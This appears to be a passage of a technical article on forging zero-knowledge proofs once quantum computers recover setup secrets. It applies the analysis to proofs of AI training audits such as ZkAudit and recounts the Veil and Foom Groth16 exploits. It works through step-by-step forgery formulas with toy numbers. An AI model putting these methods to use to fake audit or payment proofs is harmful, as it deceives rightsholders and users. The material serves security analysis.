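| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | March 2026 | 1,200 | 90 million | 1 |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | March 2026 | 1,450 | 70 million | 1 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | June 2026 | about 1,210 | 72 million | 1 |
| Luo and colleagues | July 2026 | 835 | 2 billion | 1 |
| Häner and colleagues | September 2026 | 1,457 | 39 million | 1 |
| Guang and colleagues | November 2026 | 1,246 | 11.9 million | 102 |

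*Quantum Resource Estimates for Computing Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Roetteler et al., 2017) estimated 2,330 logical qubits and about 126 billion Toffoli gates at this size. The drop since then is entirely due to better circuits.

### An attack without a deadline

Babbush and colleagues sort quantum attacks by how much time the attacker has. An on-spend attack targets a payment in transit, so the attacker must find the key before the network records the payment, which takes about 10 minutes on average for Bitcoin and 12 seconds for Ethereum. An at-rest attack targets a key that has been exposed for a long time, and the attacker has days or more. The on-setup attack on an SRS has no deadline, because the two points stay public and the attacker can keep trying until a run succeeds.

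Slow machines are therefore good enough. Guang and colleagues cite the September design's estimate of 26 days on a computer with 20,000 trapped-ion qubits. Long and colleagues cite an estimate by Cain and colleagues that about 26,000 neutral atoms could break P-256 within days, and that as few as 10,000 could do it more slowly. Although 26 days is too long to be useful against a bitcoin payment, it would be worth the wait to recover τ, because everything after that runs on a laptop.

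Finishing quickly also requires a much larger machine if its hardware is slow. Running 70 million Toffoli gates in nine minutes uses half a million specially prepared quantum states per second. According to Babbush and colleagues, a superconducting machine could set aside 25,000 physical qubits to produce them, but a machine 100 times slower would need 2.5 million. An attacker willing to wait longer could do without most of those qubits.

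Computing one logarithm also gives an attacker more from an SRS than from an account key, because it compromises every verifier that relies on those parameters. Each account key needs its own logarithm, and Babbush and colleagues estimate that a fast machine would need up to nine days to compute the keys of Ethereum's 1,000 richest accounts.

Moving to larger curves would delay an attack only briefly. Going from 256 to 1,024 bits raises the number of operations in Pollard's rho from about 2^128 to about 2^512. For Shor's algorithm, Babbush and colleagues estimate that the running time would increase by a factor of roughly 64, with almost 5,000 logical qubits. A run of 18 to 23 minutes would then take about a day. They think the first 1,024-bit curve may be broken soon after the first 256-bit one, so larger curves may give no real protection to keys that stay exposed. The same applies to an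 SRS, which is exposed for as long as anyone uses it.

### How far the hardware has to go

No existing machine can run any of these circuits at full size. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) lists processors with roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and experiments with up to 96 logical qubits. Google's estimate calls for about 400 times as many physical qubits as those processors have. Sceptics have good reason to doubt that a capable machine will arrive soon, and some of their evidence is stronger than the qubit counts.

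The length of the computation is a bigger obstacle. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports a trial by Quantinuum and JPMorganChase that used 12 logical qubits and 2,132 physical two-qubit gates. The researchers did not establish that the whole computation was fault-tolerant, meaning errors stay under control however long it runs. An attack on a 256-bit curve needs tens of millions of Toffoli gates on more than a thousand logical qubits. For the September design, errors would have to be much rarer than one in 57 billion per logical qubit and gate. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reports a record-low failure rate of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000, on Quantinuum's Helios processor. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, but they differ by several orders of magnitude.

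Announcements of logical qubits can also sound too optimistic. Infleqtion made 30 logical qubits out of 80 atoms, using a code that detects errors but cannot correct them (Ivezic, 2026, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*). When such a code finds an error, the usual remedy is to discard the run and start again. That works for short experiments, but in a computation with tens of millions of gates, nearly every run would be discarded.

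The estimates depend on hardware that nobody has built at scale, and they vary enormously. *Quantum Horizon* cites a 2022 study in which Webber and colleagues estimated that getting an answer within an hour would take 317 million physical qubits. The figures of 10,000 to 26,000 atoms are based on error-correcting codes much more efficient than the surface code.

But quantum computers are gaining the capabilities an attack needs, one by one. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2 December 2026) reported that the company had run a fault-tolerant computation on Helios while ordinary processors worked out the errors as it ran. A long attack would also need this real-time decoding. Long and colleagues cite a forecast by Dallaire-Demers and colleagues that places the first full 256-bit logarithm between 2027 and 2033, under explicit assumptions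 about hardware and error correction.

Babbush and colleagues also warn against waiting for a demonstration on small curves. They expect progress to come in jumps as each type of machine overcomes its obstacles to scaling, so breaking a 256-bit curve could come soon after breaking a 32-bit one. The owner of the first capable machine also might not announce it. Even if nobody recovers τ this decade, and sceptics could well be right about that, a developer would still be in trouble if its proofs of training have to convince people in the 2030s and 2040s.

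### How Google backed its figures, and how a false proof passed

Google kept the circuits secret and used a zero-knowledge proof to convince people that they existed. The researchers wrote a program that takes a circuit as private input, simulates it on 9,024 random inputs, checks that it adds points on secp256k1 correctly, and counts its qubits and gates. The test inputs come from hashing the circuit, so a prover can't know them before fixing the circuit. Google ran the program in SP1, a system for proving that arbitrary programs ran correctly, and wrapped the result in a short Groth16 proof.

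Groth16 is vulnerable to Shor's algorithm, but the first forgery did not need a quantum computer. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes how the security company forged an accepted proof of a circuit better than either of Google's.

| | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Trail of Bits' false proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
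| Toffoli gates | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |
| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |

These numbers are for one point addition. The company's circuit used almost 6 million Toffoli gates, but two bugs in Google's program hid this. A circuit that used none would have been a major advance.

The first bug affected how the program counted operations. Each operation in the circuit has a type code from 0 to 17, and to save time the program didn't check that codes were in this range. It used the code first to decide which counter to increase and then to carry out the operation. A carefully chosen code outside the range made the program skip the counter but still perform the gate.

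The second bug let the company's circuit wipe qubits, which quantum gates cannot do because they must be reversible. The program didn't check that a Toffoli gate's three qubits were different. When all three are the same qubit q, the gate computes q XOR (q AND q), which is always 0. The company could then build its circuit from ordinary logic gates, which take much less space because they don't have to keep earlier values.

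Google's original verifier accepted the proof under the same verification key as the genuine proofs. This key is the value that identifies the checked program. Nobody could have told the proof from a real one by inspecting it. The cryptography had still worked correctly, because Groth16 and SP1 guarantee that the program accepted some private input, and it had. Google patched the program, and Babbush and colleagues recorded the fix in a revision of their paper on 15 April 2026. Their estimates stand, and since June Schrottenloher's open circuits have supported similar figures without requiring anyone to trust a proof.

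To produce a proof of training, the developer feeds private data and weights into a program that checks the training. A malformed dataset could exploit a bug in that program, just as the malformed circuit exploited a bug in the program that checked it. Engineers can fix such a bug and reject proofs made with the old program. But the fix doesn't stop a forger who knows the secrets behind the Groth16 parameters, because that forger can make a proof without running the program.

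## KZG commitments in a training audit: proving a false statement

A forger who has recovered τ can make a false proof about AI training without exploiting any bug. The algebra is short enough to follow in full for ZkAudit, a system that covers both how a company trained a model and what was in its data. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues designed it for disputes in which neither side trusts the other (*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, 2024). For example, a photographer may want to know whether a company trained an image classifier on her pictures, but the company refuses to show anyone its data.

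The company first publishes a hash of every training example, in sorted order. Public random bits then determine the order of the examples in training. The company trains the model, proves the training steps one batch at a time, and publishes the proofs with a hash of the finished weights. The model's architecture is public. Later, anyone can send the company an audit function F, which takes the data and the weights as inputs. The company runs F in private and publishes the answer, with a proof that it used the data and weights that match the published hashes.

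Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers and a film recommender. On three image datasets, accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. For a copyright audit, the company proves that the features of every training picture differ enough from those of the rightsholder's picture. This audit cost $108 on a set of 1,020 flower photographs.

ZkAudit makes its proofs with halo2, a library first written for Zcash that supports two commitment schemes, KZG and the inner-product argument. The inner-product argument needs no ceremony but gives larger proofs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues focus on KZG, and their SRS comes from a continuing public ceremony that had more than 75 participants at the time. One run of the quantum computation whose resources Babbush and colleagues estimated would recover the setup secret τ. Suppose somebody has run it.

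### Opening a commitment at one point

The earlier toy ceremony has public points G, 7G and 49G. The secret exponent τ is 7, and an honest company doesn't know it. To commit to the polynomial p(X) = X² + 3, the company adds 49G and 3G and publishes C = 52G. In general, C = p(τ)G.

A verifier now asks for the value of p at z = 2. The true answer is y = 7. To prove it, the company uses the fact that X − z divides p(X) − y exactly when p(z) = y. Here X² + 3 − 7 = (X + 2)(X − 2), so the quotient

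q(X) = (p(X) − y)/(X − z)

is X + 2. The company commits to the quotient in the same way as before, by adding 7G and 2G. The resulting point, W = q(τ)G = 9G, is the whole opening proof.

The verifier knows C, y, z and W, and has the points G′ and τG′ from the SRS. It checks one equation between two pairings:

e(C − yG, G′) = e(W, τG′ − zG′)

A pairing depends only on the product of the two hidden numbers, so this check tests whether p(τ) − y equals q(τ) × (τ − z). In the example, 52 − 7 = 45 and 9 × (7 − 2) = 45.

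Kate and colleagues point out that a polynomial p can also store a list, with p(1) as the first record, p(2) as the second, and so on. In that case, the company has just proved that the second record in a hidden list is 7.

Suppose the company wants to show 50 instead. Dividing X² + 3 − 50 by X − 2 leaves a remainder of 58, so there is no polynomial quotient to commit to. To forge the proof, the company would need the point (1/(τ − 2))G. Kate and colleagues prove that the scheme is binding on the assumption that nobody can compute such a point from the SRS, for any number in place of the 2.

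### Opening it to a false value

Someone who knows τ can work out 1/(τ − z) with ordinary arithmetic. Solving the verifier's equation for W then gives a valid opening for any y:

W = (τ − z)⁻¹(C − yG)

In the toy field, 1/(7 − 2) is 81, because 5 × 81 = 405 = 4 × 101 + 1. To open C to 50, the forger computes C − 50G = 2G and multiplies it by 81, which gives 162G, or 61G.

| Claimed value of p(2) | W | 52 − y | W's multiplier × 5 | Result |
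|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (true) | 9G | 45 | 45 | accepted |
| 50 (false) | 9G | 2 | 45 | rejected |
| 50 (false) | 61G | 2 | 305 = 2 | accepted |

The formula contains C but not p, so the forger doesn't need to have made the commitment or know anything about its contents. An outsider who has never seen the company's list can forge a proof that record 2 is 50. On a real curve, the outsider sees C only as a point and can't tell that it is 52G, but can still subtract yG from it and multiply the result. The forgery fails only when z = τ, which happens about once in 10^76 tries if z is random.

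An outsider can do less with C than its owner can. A verifier who collected enough forged openings to reconstruct the whole polynomial could recompute the commitment and would normally get something other than C. To pass that test, the forger needs a false polynomial with the same value at τ as the committed one. The owner knows that p(7) = 52 and can pick another polynomial with that value at 7, such as X + 45. An outsider would first have to find the 52 by computing the discrete logarithm of C, which takes another quantum run for every commitment. However, verifiers in these proof systems ask for only one value, so they cannot detect the forgery.

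The original paper by Kate and colleagues openly calls KZG a trapdoor commitment, with the setup secret as the trapdoor. It also describes a variant that hides p more thoroughly by mixing in a second, random polynomial. The forger's formula works for this variant too, with one more point to subtract.

*Breaking into the vault of Loki* works through a false opening on BLS12-381, the curve used in the Ethereum ceremony. The committed polynomial equals 1,564 at X = 1, but the forged proof gives its value as 3. The forgery didn't need a quantum computer because the setup used a faulty τ that satisfied τ^32 = −1, which lets a forger compute (1/(τ − 1))G from the published points without finding τ. No such shortcut is known for a properly random τ, so a forger has to recover τ itself.

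### From one opening to a whole proof

halo2 builds on PLONK, a proof system in which the prover and verifier go through four steps, as Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru explain in *PlonK* (2025):

1. The prover commits to polynomials that record the values at every gate of the circuit.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge point z.
3. The prover replies with the alleged values of the polynomials at z.
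4. The verifier checks that these values satisfy an equation, and the prover opens the commitments to show that the values are correct.

The verifier sees only a handful of numbers, however long the computation was. It has no evidence for them except the openings.

Return to the model with a single weight. Training on one example moves the weight from 3 to 5, and a dishonest company wants to prove that it ended at 50. Let the claimed final weight w′ be public, so that the verifier computes its part of the equation without help. With Z = (X − 1)(X − 2), the two training equations hold exactly when some polynomial H satisfies

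L·R = O − 4w′(X − 1) + H·Z

An honest company has w′ = 5 and commits to L = 4 − X, R = 8 − 6X, O = 6X and H = 6. With these polynomials, the two sides are equal at every X.

The forger, who knows that τ is 7, first publishes four arbitrary points, 11G, 20G, 6G and 8G, as the commitments to L, R, O and H, without choosing any polynomials for them. Suppose the challenge is z = 17. Z(17) is 38, and the public part, −4 × 50 × 16, is 32 in the field, so the values of L, R, O and H at 17 must satisfy L·R = O + 32 + 38·H.

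The forger picks L = 30, R = 4 and O = 9 at random. The left side is 120, which is 19 modulo 101, so 38·H must equal 19 − 9 − 32 = −22, or 79. Since 1/38 is 8, H = 79 × 8 = 26. The forger must then open the four commitments to these numbers, which requires 1/(7 − 17). This inverse is 10, because −10 × 10 = −100 = 1.

| Polynomial | Commitment | Claimed value at 17 | Opening proof |
|---|---|---|---|
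| L | 11G | 30 | 10 × (11 − 30)G = 12G |
| R | 20G | 4 | 10 × (20 − 4)G = 59G |
| O | 6G | 9 | 10 × (6 − 9)G = 71G |
| H | 8G | 26 | 10 × (8 − 26)G = 22G |

All four openings pass the pairing check, and the values satisfy the equation, so the verifier accepts that the final weight is 50. The forger never used the training example, its correct answer or the starting weight. An honest prover needs a witness because its polynomials have to satisfy the constraints at every gate, while the forger only needs a few values that satisfy the equation at one point, and can choose them after learning the point.

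In the full PLONK protocol, the verifier also checks the wiring, that is, that the output of one gate is the input of the next. These conditions become extra terms in the same equation, so the forger still has only one equation to satisfy. To save space, the prover sends only some of the values. The verifier combines the remaining commitments into one that should open to zero, and a forger can open it to zero whatever it contains.

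A finished PLONK proof has nine curve points and six numbers. Two of the points are opening proofs, one for z and one for a fixed multiple of z. To find them, a forger can carry out the verifier's calculation almost to the end, then multiply one point by 1/(τ − z) and the other by the matching factor. Forging a proof therefore takes about as much work as checking one. In ZkAudit's tests, an honest proof of one training step on one picture took 47.5 to 328.3 seconds to generate, depending on numerical precision, and about 10 milliseconds to check.

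In *How (Not) to Simulate PLONK*, Sefranek wrote out the whole procedure in order to prove that PLONK is zero-knowledge. His simulator takes τ, the circuit description, and the public inputs, and returns a complete proof that satisfies the verifier. An honest prover must find a quotient polynomial, but the simulator needs only the quotient's value at τ, which it gets by dividing one number by another.

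Sefranek shows that even an observer with unlimited computing power cannot reliably tell simulated proofs of true statements from honest ones. The observer's advantage is at most (5n + 2)/p for a circuit with n gates and a field of p elements. With a million gates and a field of 10^76 elements, that is less than 1 in 10^69. The result applies to PLONK as patched in June 2022, after Sefranek found that the earlier version leaked information about the witness. The simulator builds proofs of false statements in the same way, although there are no honest proofs to compare them with.

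A careless forger could still leave evidence in two of the six numbers, which are values of public polynomials that describe the circuit's wiring. Someone with τ can open the commitments to these polynomials with false values, and the verifier will accept. But anyone can recompute the true values from the circuit, and a mismatch would show that the proof is forged. Sefranek's simulator avoids this mismatch by using the true values.

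His construction covers plain PLONK. The version in halo2 adds lookup tables, which ZkAudit uses for functions that are awkward to express with additions and multiplications. The verifier checks the tables through further commitments and openings at random points, so the same method applies.

### Why unpredictable challenges don't help

In practice, instead of receiving challenges from a verifier, the prover computes each one by hashing the circuit, the public inputs and everything in the proof so far. This is called the Fiat–Shamir method.

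A forger with τ can follow this rule exactly. Sefranek's simulator publishes its commitments, computes the hash honestly and accepts the result. If the hash in the toy example had given 60 instead of 17, the forger would have solved a different equation and used 1/(7 − 60) in the openings. A stronger hash function wouldn't prevent the forgery, and neither would a live verifier who chose challenges at random. Unpredictable challenges stop cheating only if the prover can't change its answers after seeing them, and with KZG that depends on τ staying secret.

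Fiat–Shamir can also fail in a way that engineers can fix. Gabizon and colleagues first described the hash without the public inputs, which can allow attacks, and added the inputs after Sean Bowe noticed the omission. The forgery with τ works even when the hash includes everything it should.

The security proofs for PLONK don't rule it out either, because they assume that τ is unknown. Gabizon and colleagues consider provers who build every point from the SRS and can state the coefficients they used. They show that if such a prover cheats, its coefficients give away τ. The forged opening from earlier illustrates this. Suppose the forger admits that W is 61 times G. Then

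X² + 3 − 50 − 61(X − 2) = X² − 61X + 75

must be zero at X = τ. Its roots in the field are 7 and 54, and the public point 7G shows which one is right. So cheating is as hard as computing τ from the SRS, which Gabizon and colleagues assume to be infeasible. Shor's algorithm makes it feasible.

*Plonk is Simulation Extractable in ROM Under Falsifiable Assumptions* (Lipmaa, 2025) proves a stronger property without that restriction on how provers build points. It shows that even someone who has seen simulated proofs can't produce a new one without knowing a witness. The proof also assumes that certain computations are infeasible, but at least one of them must be feasible for anyone who has τ, because τ lets them forge proofs.

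### One secret for every circuit

The forger's formula is the same for every circuit. The verifier's description of a PLONK circuit consists mainly of eight KZG commitments, five for the types of gate and three for the wiring. Anyone can compute them from the SRS and the public circuit. To attack another circuit, the forger substitutes that circuit's eight commitments and keeps the same τ.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage. An auditor can invent a function F years after training, and the company can answer without a new ceremony. Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) use the same ceremony in *ZKML* for a related system, which proves that a hidden model produced a given output. They write that one setup serves all models and proofs, and the ceremony covers sizes up to 2^28, or about 268 million.

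Computing a single discrete logarithm could therefore let an attacker forge proofs of training, audit answers and proofs about a model's outputs, as well as proofs in any unrelated product that relies on the same file. The ceremony is still open to new participants, and every contribution changes τ, so systems that adopted different versions of the file have different secrets. An attacker would need to compute a separate logarithm for each version.

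Developers who use halo2 can avoid the ceremony secret τ by choosing the inner-product argument, but its security still depends on discrete logarithms. Chen and colleagues leave the choice to the user and warn that the inner-product argument makes proofs larger and slower to check.

### What a forged audit can claim

Suppose the company did train on the photographer's picture. If it knows τ, it can still forge a proof that nothing in its dataset resembles her work, and the proof will pass her audit.

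A company that has the setup secret can also forge the model's history. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues assume in their security analysis that one compromised proof compromises the whole protocol. A company that proves its training in separate steps could prove every step honestly except the last, then forge that one so that it ends in the hash of a completely different model. The forged step could also break the rule about data order, which exists because a trainer who controls the order can plant hidden behaviour in a model.

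The verifier fixes the circuit, which limits the kind of statement a forger can prove. If the circuit describes a particular architecture and training procedure, a forged proof can't be about a different one. If it compares pictures with the photographer's, the forger can choose the result of the comparison but can't make the proof about something else. Each proof is also tied to its public inputs, which include the published hashes and the answer to the audit. The hash that produces the challenges covers these inputs, so nobody can attach a finished proof to different ones. But the forger can make a new proof for any inputs the verifier will accept.

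The attack doesn't break the hashes of the data and weights. They contain no curve points, and knowing τ doesn't help anyone find a second dataset with the same hashes. If a court orders the company to hand over its data, the company must produce the examples it committed to, including the photographer's picture, or admit that it can't match its own hashes. Anyone with access to the data could then run F again and show that the company's answer was false. If the company had committed to its data with KZG instead, it could use τ to present a different dataset that matched the same commitment.

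The check that connects the published hashes to the proof doesn't stop a forger, because it is part of the circuit. An honest company has to hash its private weights inside the proof and show that the result equals the published value. A forger skips this along with the rest of the computation. It could even publish random strings instead of hashes, before collecting any data, and still produce accepted proofs about the supposed dataset. The deception would be discovered only if somebody demanded the data.

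Outsiders could use τ against an honest company too. A ZkAudit proof doesn't identify who made it, so a rival could take the company's published hashes and forge a proof that the photographer's picture is in the dataset. A verifier that accepts proofs from any source would accept the forgery. The company could sign its genuine proofs so that people would ignore unsigned ones, as long as its signing key was safe from a quantum computer. It could also publish its own proof that the picture is absent. If both proofs were accepted for the same hashes, people would know that the proof system had failed, but not whether the picture was in the dataset.

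## Foom and Veil: Groth16 proofs accepted for any statement

In February 2026, people forged Groth16 proofs against two live cryptocurrency services, Veil and Foom, and withdrew money they had never deposited. They needed only ordinary computers. Both projects had skipped the second phase of Groth16's setup, so a number that should have been secret still had its starting value of 1. A quantum attacker who computed one discrete logarithm could forge proofs in much the same way against a Groth16 verifier whose setup was complete.

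### The withdrawals

Veil is a privacy pool on Base, an Ethereum rollup. Users deposit 0.1 ETH and can later withdraw it to a different account by proving that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which. Veil's code derives from an older pool called Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash ties a secret number called a nullifier to each deposit and rejects any withdrawal whose nullifier has appeared before (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024, *SoK: What Don't We Know?*).

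On 20 or 21 February, an attacker withdrew 2.9 ETH from Veil, worth about $5,700 according to DefiLlama, a site that tracks cryptocurrency projects. According to zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, the attacker made 29 withdrawals in a single transaction, each with a forged proof and an invented nullifier. The nullifiers ran from dead0000 to dead001c in hexadecimal.

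zkSecurity, a company that audits such systems, gives the loss as 5 ETH in its summary and 2.9 ETH in its table. The larger figure probably includes 2.025 ETH that Decurity, another security firm, moved to safety from Veil's other pools. According to rekt.news' *Default Settings*, Decurity gave this money back, and the attacker later returned the 2.9 ETH without explanation.

Foom is a lottery on Ethereum and Base that uses Groth16 proofs to check withdrawals. On 26 February, duha_real, a member of zkSecurity's team, took 99.97% of the tokens on Base with ten forged withdrawals. The same day, Decurity independently took 99.99% of the tokens on Ethereum with 30. rekt.news' *The Unfinished Proof* reports that Decurity returned its tokens within hours and received a $100,000 fee.

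duha_real kept the tokens from Base. Foom had publicly challenged hackers to take them, with the single condition "THE ONLY RULE IS CODE". The team then asked for 90% back, but gave in after a public dispute. zkSecurity calls both withdrawals rescues. It has an interest in describing its own colleague's actions that way, but Foom's terms did allow him to keep the money. The challenge had been open since June 2025, so a prize of about $500,000 went unclaimed for eight months, although anyone could see the flaw in the verifier's published parameters.

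Estimates of the total taken from Foom range from $1.4 million to $2.26 million. zkSecurity and rekt.news agree that about 24.3 trillion tokens were involved, so the estimates differ mostly in the token price they use. QuillAudits' *FoomCash $1.6M Exploit* (2026) counts about $1.3 million on Ethereum and $316,000 on Base, and refers to an attacker because its analysts did not yet know about the rescue. The $2.26 million figure is the sum of the $1.84 million that Decurity returned, Decurity's fee, and $320,000 for duha_real. Those amounts imply a token price about 40% higher on Ethereum than on Base. zkSecurity's *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* puts the Base tokens at around $500,000, which matches the advertised prize.

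### One equation and two setup phases

A Groth16 proof consists of three curve points, A and C from the first group and B from the second. The verifier checks one equation:

e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(vk_x, γ) · e(C, δ)

Here α, β, γ and δ are fixed points, and each hides a number that goes by the same letter. Multiplying pairings adds the products of their hidden numbers, so the verifier is checking that

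A·B = α·β + vk_x·γ + C·δ

The first term on the right is the same for every proof about a given circuit. The verifier computes the point vk_x from the public inputs. With one public input c, vk_x is a fixed point plus c times another fixed point. C contains the prover's private values.

The setup has two phases. The first produces points that encode the powers of τ, alone and multiplied by α or β. These points don't depend on the circuit, so many projects can use them. The second phase combines them with the polynomials that describe one circuit. This gives a proving key, which people use to make proofs, and a much shorter verification key. The second phase also introduces δ, which its participants build up from random shares, as was done for τ.

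According to *Snarky Ceremonies*, Groth16 is sound if each phase of the setup has at least one honest participant. If the second phase is skipped, Groth16 is not sound, even if the first phase was run perfectly.

Veil and Foom both used snarkjs, a popular program for making Groth16 proofs. When snarkjs creates the keys for a new circuit, it sets γ and δ to 1, so both points equal the starting point G′. The value of δ is a placeholder that the first contribution to the second phase replaces. γ stays at 1, which is harmless as long as nobody knows δ. Neither project made a contribution, so δ still equaled γ in both verifiers.

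Honest users would not have noticed anything, because deposits and withdrawals worked and the proofs kept users' private values hidden. *Snarky Ceremonies* shows that completeness and zero-knowledge hold even if nobody honest contributed to the setup. Pashov Audit Group had audited Veil, but the verifier was outside the audit's scope.

### Forging with γ = δ

If γ and δ are equal, the last two terms of the equation combine to (vk_x + C)·γ. A forger sets C = −vk_x to make this zero, which leaves A·B = α·β. The forger satisfies that by copying A = α and B = β from the verification key. The proof passes for any public inputs because vk_x cancels out.

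zkSecurity demonstrates this with a circuit for proving that someone knows two numbers whose product is c. Here is the same circuit in the toy group of 101 elements, with α = 11, β = 20 and γ = 1. The point vk_x is then cG. After a proper second phase, let δ be 4.

| Claim | δ | A | B | C | A·B | α·β + vk_x·γ + C·δ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 6, using 2 and 3 | 4 | 13 | 23 | 94 | 97 | 18 + 6 + 73 = 97 | accepted |
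| c = 10, using 2 and 3 | 4 | 13 | 23 | 94 | 97 | 18 + 10 + 73 = 0 | rejected |
| c = 10, using no factors | 1 | 11 | 20 | 91 | 18 | 18 + 10 + 91 = 18 | accepted |
| c = 10, using no factors | 4 | 11 | 20 | 91 | 18 | 18 + 10 + 61 = 89 | rejected |

The third row shows the forgery used against Veil and Foom, with C = −10 = 91. The last row shows that the same proof fails once the second phase has taken place.

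This is universal forgery, but the rest of each contract still limited what the forgers could take. Each forged withdrawal from Veil paid out 0.1 ETH, like a real one, and needed a new nullifier. At Foom, QuillAudits found that the forger repeated the withdrawal by changing only the nullifier and recomputing the proof element C.

The mistake is easy to detect because the verification key contains the same point twice. After the withdrawals from Foom, the security company Dedaub searched many blockchains for contracts with this repetition. It found a few relevant verifiers, but none with significant recent activity or money.

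### First route: the ratio of γ to δ

Now suppose a project has completed both phases and nobody knows δ. To make the last two terms cancel, a forger needs vk_x·γ + C·δ = 0, so

C = −(γ/δ)·vk_x

A and B can again be copies of α and β. The only secret in this formula is the ratio γ/δ, and the verification key contains both γG′ and δG′. The ratio is the discrete logarithm between these two points, so one run of Shor's algorithm is enough to find it. In the toy example, γ/δ is 1/4, which is 76. For c = 10, the forger computes C = −76 × 10 = 48. The verifier gets 48 × 4 = 91 for the last term, and 18 + 10 + 91 is 18, as required.

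In the Veil and Foom verifiers, the ratio between γ and δ was 1, so the forgers already knew it. In a verifier with a complete setup, the ratio is a number that nobody has computed yet. An auditor can check that γ and δ differ, but not whether somebody has learned their ratio.

The verification key contains these points in the second curve group. On BN254, a coordinate in that group is two numbers instead of one, so each point addition in the quantum circuit takes more computation. An attacker who has the proving key can usually avoid the extra work. In snarkjs, the proving key also includes δG, which is in the first group, and γ is left at 1, so computing δ from G and δG gives the same ratio.

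Rejecting proofs in which A equals α and B equals β would stop only a careless forger, because anyone can rerandomise a Groth16 proof, turning an accepted proof into a different accepted proof of the same statement. For example, doubling A and halving B leaves their product unchanged. A second adjustment, which adds a random multiple of δ to B and changes C to compensate, makes the forgery look like an ordinary proof.

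Each circuit has its own second phase and therefore its own δ, so the ratio lets an attacker forge proofs for only one circuit. But SP1, the system that Google used for the proof about its quantum circuits, passes proofs about many programs through the same Groth16 circuit and treats the program's identifier as a public input. An attacker who knew that circuit's ratio could forge proofs about all of those programs.

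### Second route: τ alone

The other route follows the honest prover almost to the end. Groth writes U, V and W for the polynomials that hold the left-hand values, right-hand values and outputs of the circuit's equations, which were L, R and O in the toy training proof. He writes t for the polynomial that is zero at every equation's position, previously Z. In an honest proof, U·V − W is a multiple of t, with quotient H. Leaving out the random numbers that hide the witness, the prover computes

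A = α + U(τ)

B = β + V(τ)

C = (P + H(τ)·t(τ))/δ

P is the private variables' share of the sum β·U(τ) + α·V(τ) + W(τ). The public inputs' share is vk_x·γ, which the verifier computes. Multiplying A by B gives

α·β + β·U(τ) + α·V(τ) + U(τ)·V(τ)

and the right-hand side of the verifier's equation is

α·β + β·U(τ) + α·V(τ) + W(τ) + H(τ)·t(τ)

Most terms appear in both expressions and cancel. The verifier's equation therefore holds exactly when

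U(τ)·V(τ) = W(τ) + H(τ)·t(τ)

An honest prover doesn't know τ, so it has to build H(τ)·t(τ)/δ from points in the proving key. These points encode t(τ)/δ, τ·t(τ)/δ and so on, so the prover can combine them into this term only if H is a polynomial whose coefficients it knows. No such polynomial exists if the values don't satisfy every equation in the circuit.

A forger who knows τ doesn't need a polynomial. The verifier's equation involves H only through its value at τ, so the forger can replace it with the number

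h = (U(τ)·V(τ) − W(τ))/t(τ)

and multiply the published point (t(τ)/δ)G by h. This number exists for any private values, however wrong, because t(τ) is zero only if τ happens to be one of the positions assigned to the equations.

In the toy circuit, τ is 7 and t(X) = X − 1. The circuit has only one equation, so U, V and W are constants. To forge a proof that 2 × 3 = 10, the forger sets U = 2, V = 3 and W = 10. Then h = (6 − 10)/(7 − 1) = −4/6. Since 1/6 is 17 in the field, h = −68 = 33.

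The proving key contains 5G for the first factor, 28G for the second and 52G for t(τ)/δ. The forger adds 2 × 5G, 3 × 28G and 33 × 52G to get C = 93G. A and B are the same as in an honest proof with factors 2 and 3, so their hidden numbers are 13 and 23. The verifier accepts because 13 × 23 and 18 + 10 + 93 × 4 both equal 97.

(Somebody could have proved c = 10 honestly with the factors 2 and 5. In a circuit that checks a training run, a false claim may have no private values that satisfy all the equations, and the forger's formula works there too.)

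The secret numbers α and β are meant to force a prover to use the same private values in A, B and C. The forger does use the same values in all three, so α and β offer no protection. The forger never learns δ and doesn't need to, because the proving key contains points already divided by it, so it doesn't matter how many honest people took part in the second phase.

Setting every private value to zero works just as well. In the toy circuit, U and V are then zero and h = −10/6 = 32. For a circuit that describes a training run, the forger then doesn't have to run the training or invent a plausible history of weights. The forger only has to work out what the public inputs, such as the commitments to the dataset and the weights, contribute to U, V and W.

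The forger can also add the usual random numbers to A and B and adjust C to match, which makes the forged proof as hard to detect as one from Groth's simulator.

This forgery needs only the secret τ, because the proving key already supplies every point that depends on the other secrets. Fuchsbauer's simulator needs a second secret as well.

But the forger needs the proving key for this route. Privacy pools have to publish it because their users make their own proofs. A developer that proves its own training has the key but could withhold it from everyone else. An outsider who knew τ would then lack the points needed to build C and would have to use the first route, which requires only the verification key.

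### How many logarithms, and how many circuits

Bellare, Riepel and Shea (2025) expect the first capable quantum computers to be able to compute only a few discrete logarithms. They ask whether an attacker who uses those computations on a scheme's public parameters can compromise many users. The answer varies a lot between schemes. Some signature schemes, such as Okamoto's, keep their full security, but with Groth16 one logarithm is enough to forge proofs by either route.

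| Target | Logarithms | Also needed | Proofs the attacker can forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veil or Foom, γ = δ | none | verification key | any statement about that circuit |
| Groth16, ratio γ/δ | one per circuit | verification key | any statement about that circuit |
| Groth16, τ | one per first phase | proving key of each circuit | any statement about any circuit built on that first phase |
| PLONK with KZG, τ | one per SRS | public description of each circuit | any statement about any circuit that uses that SRS |

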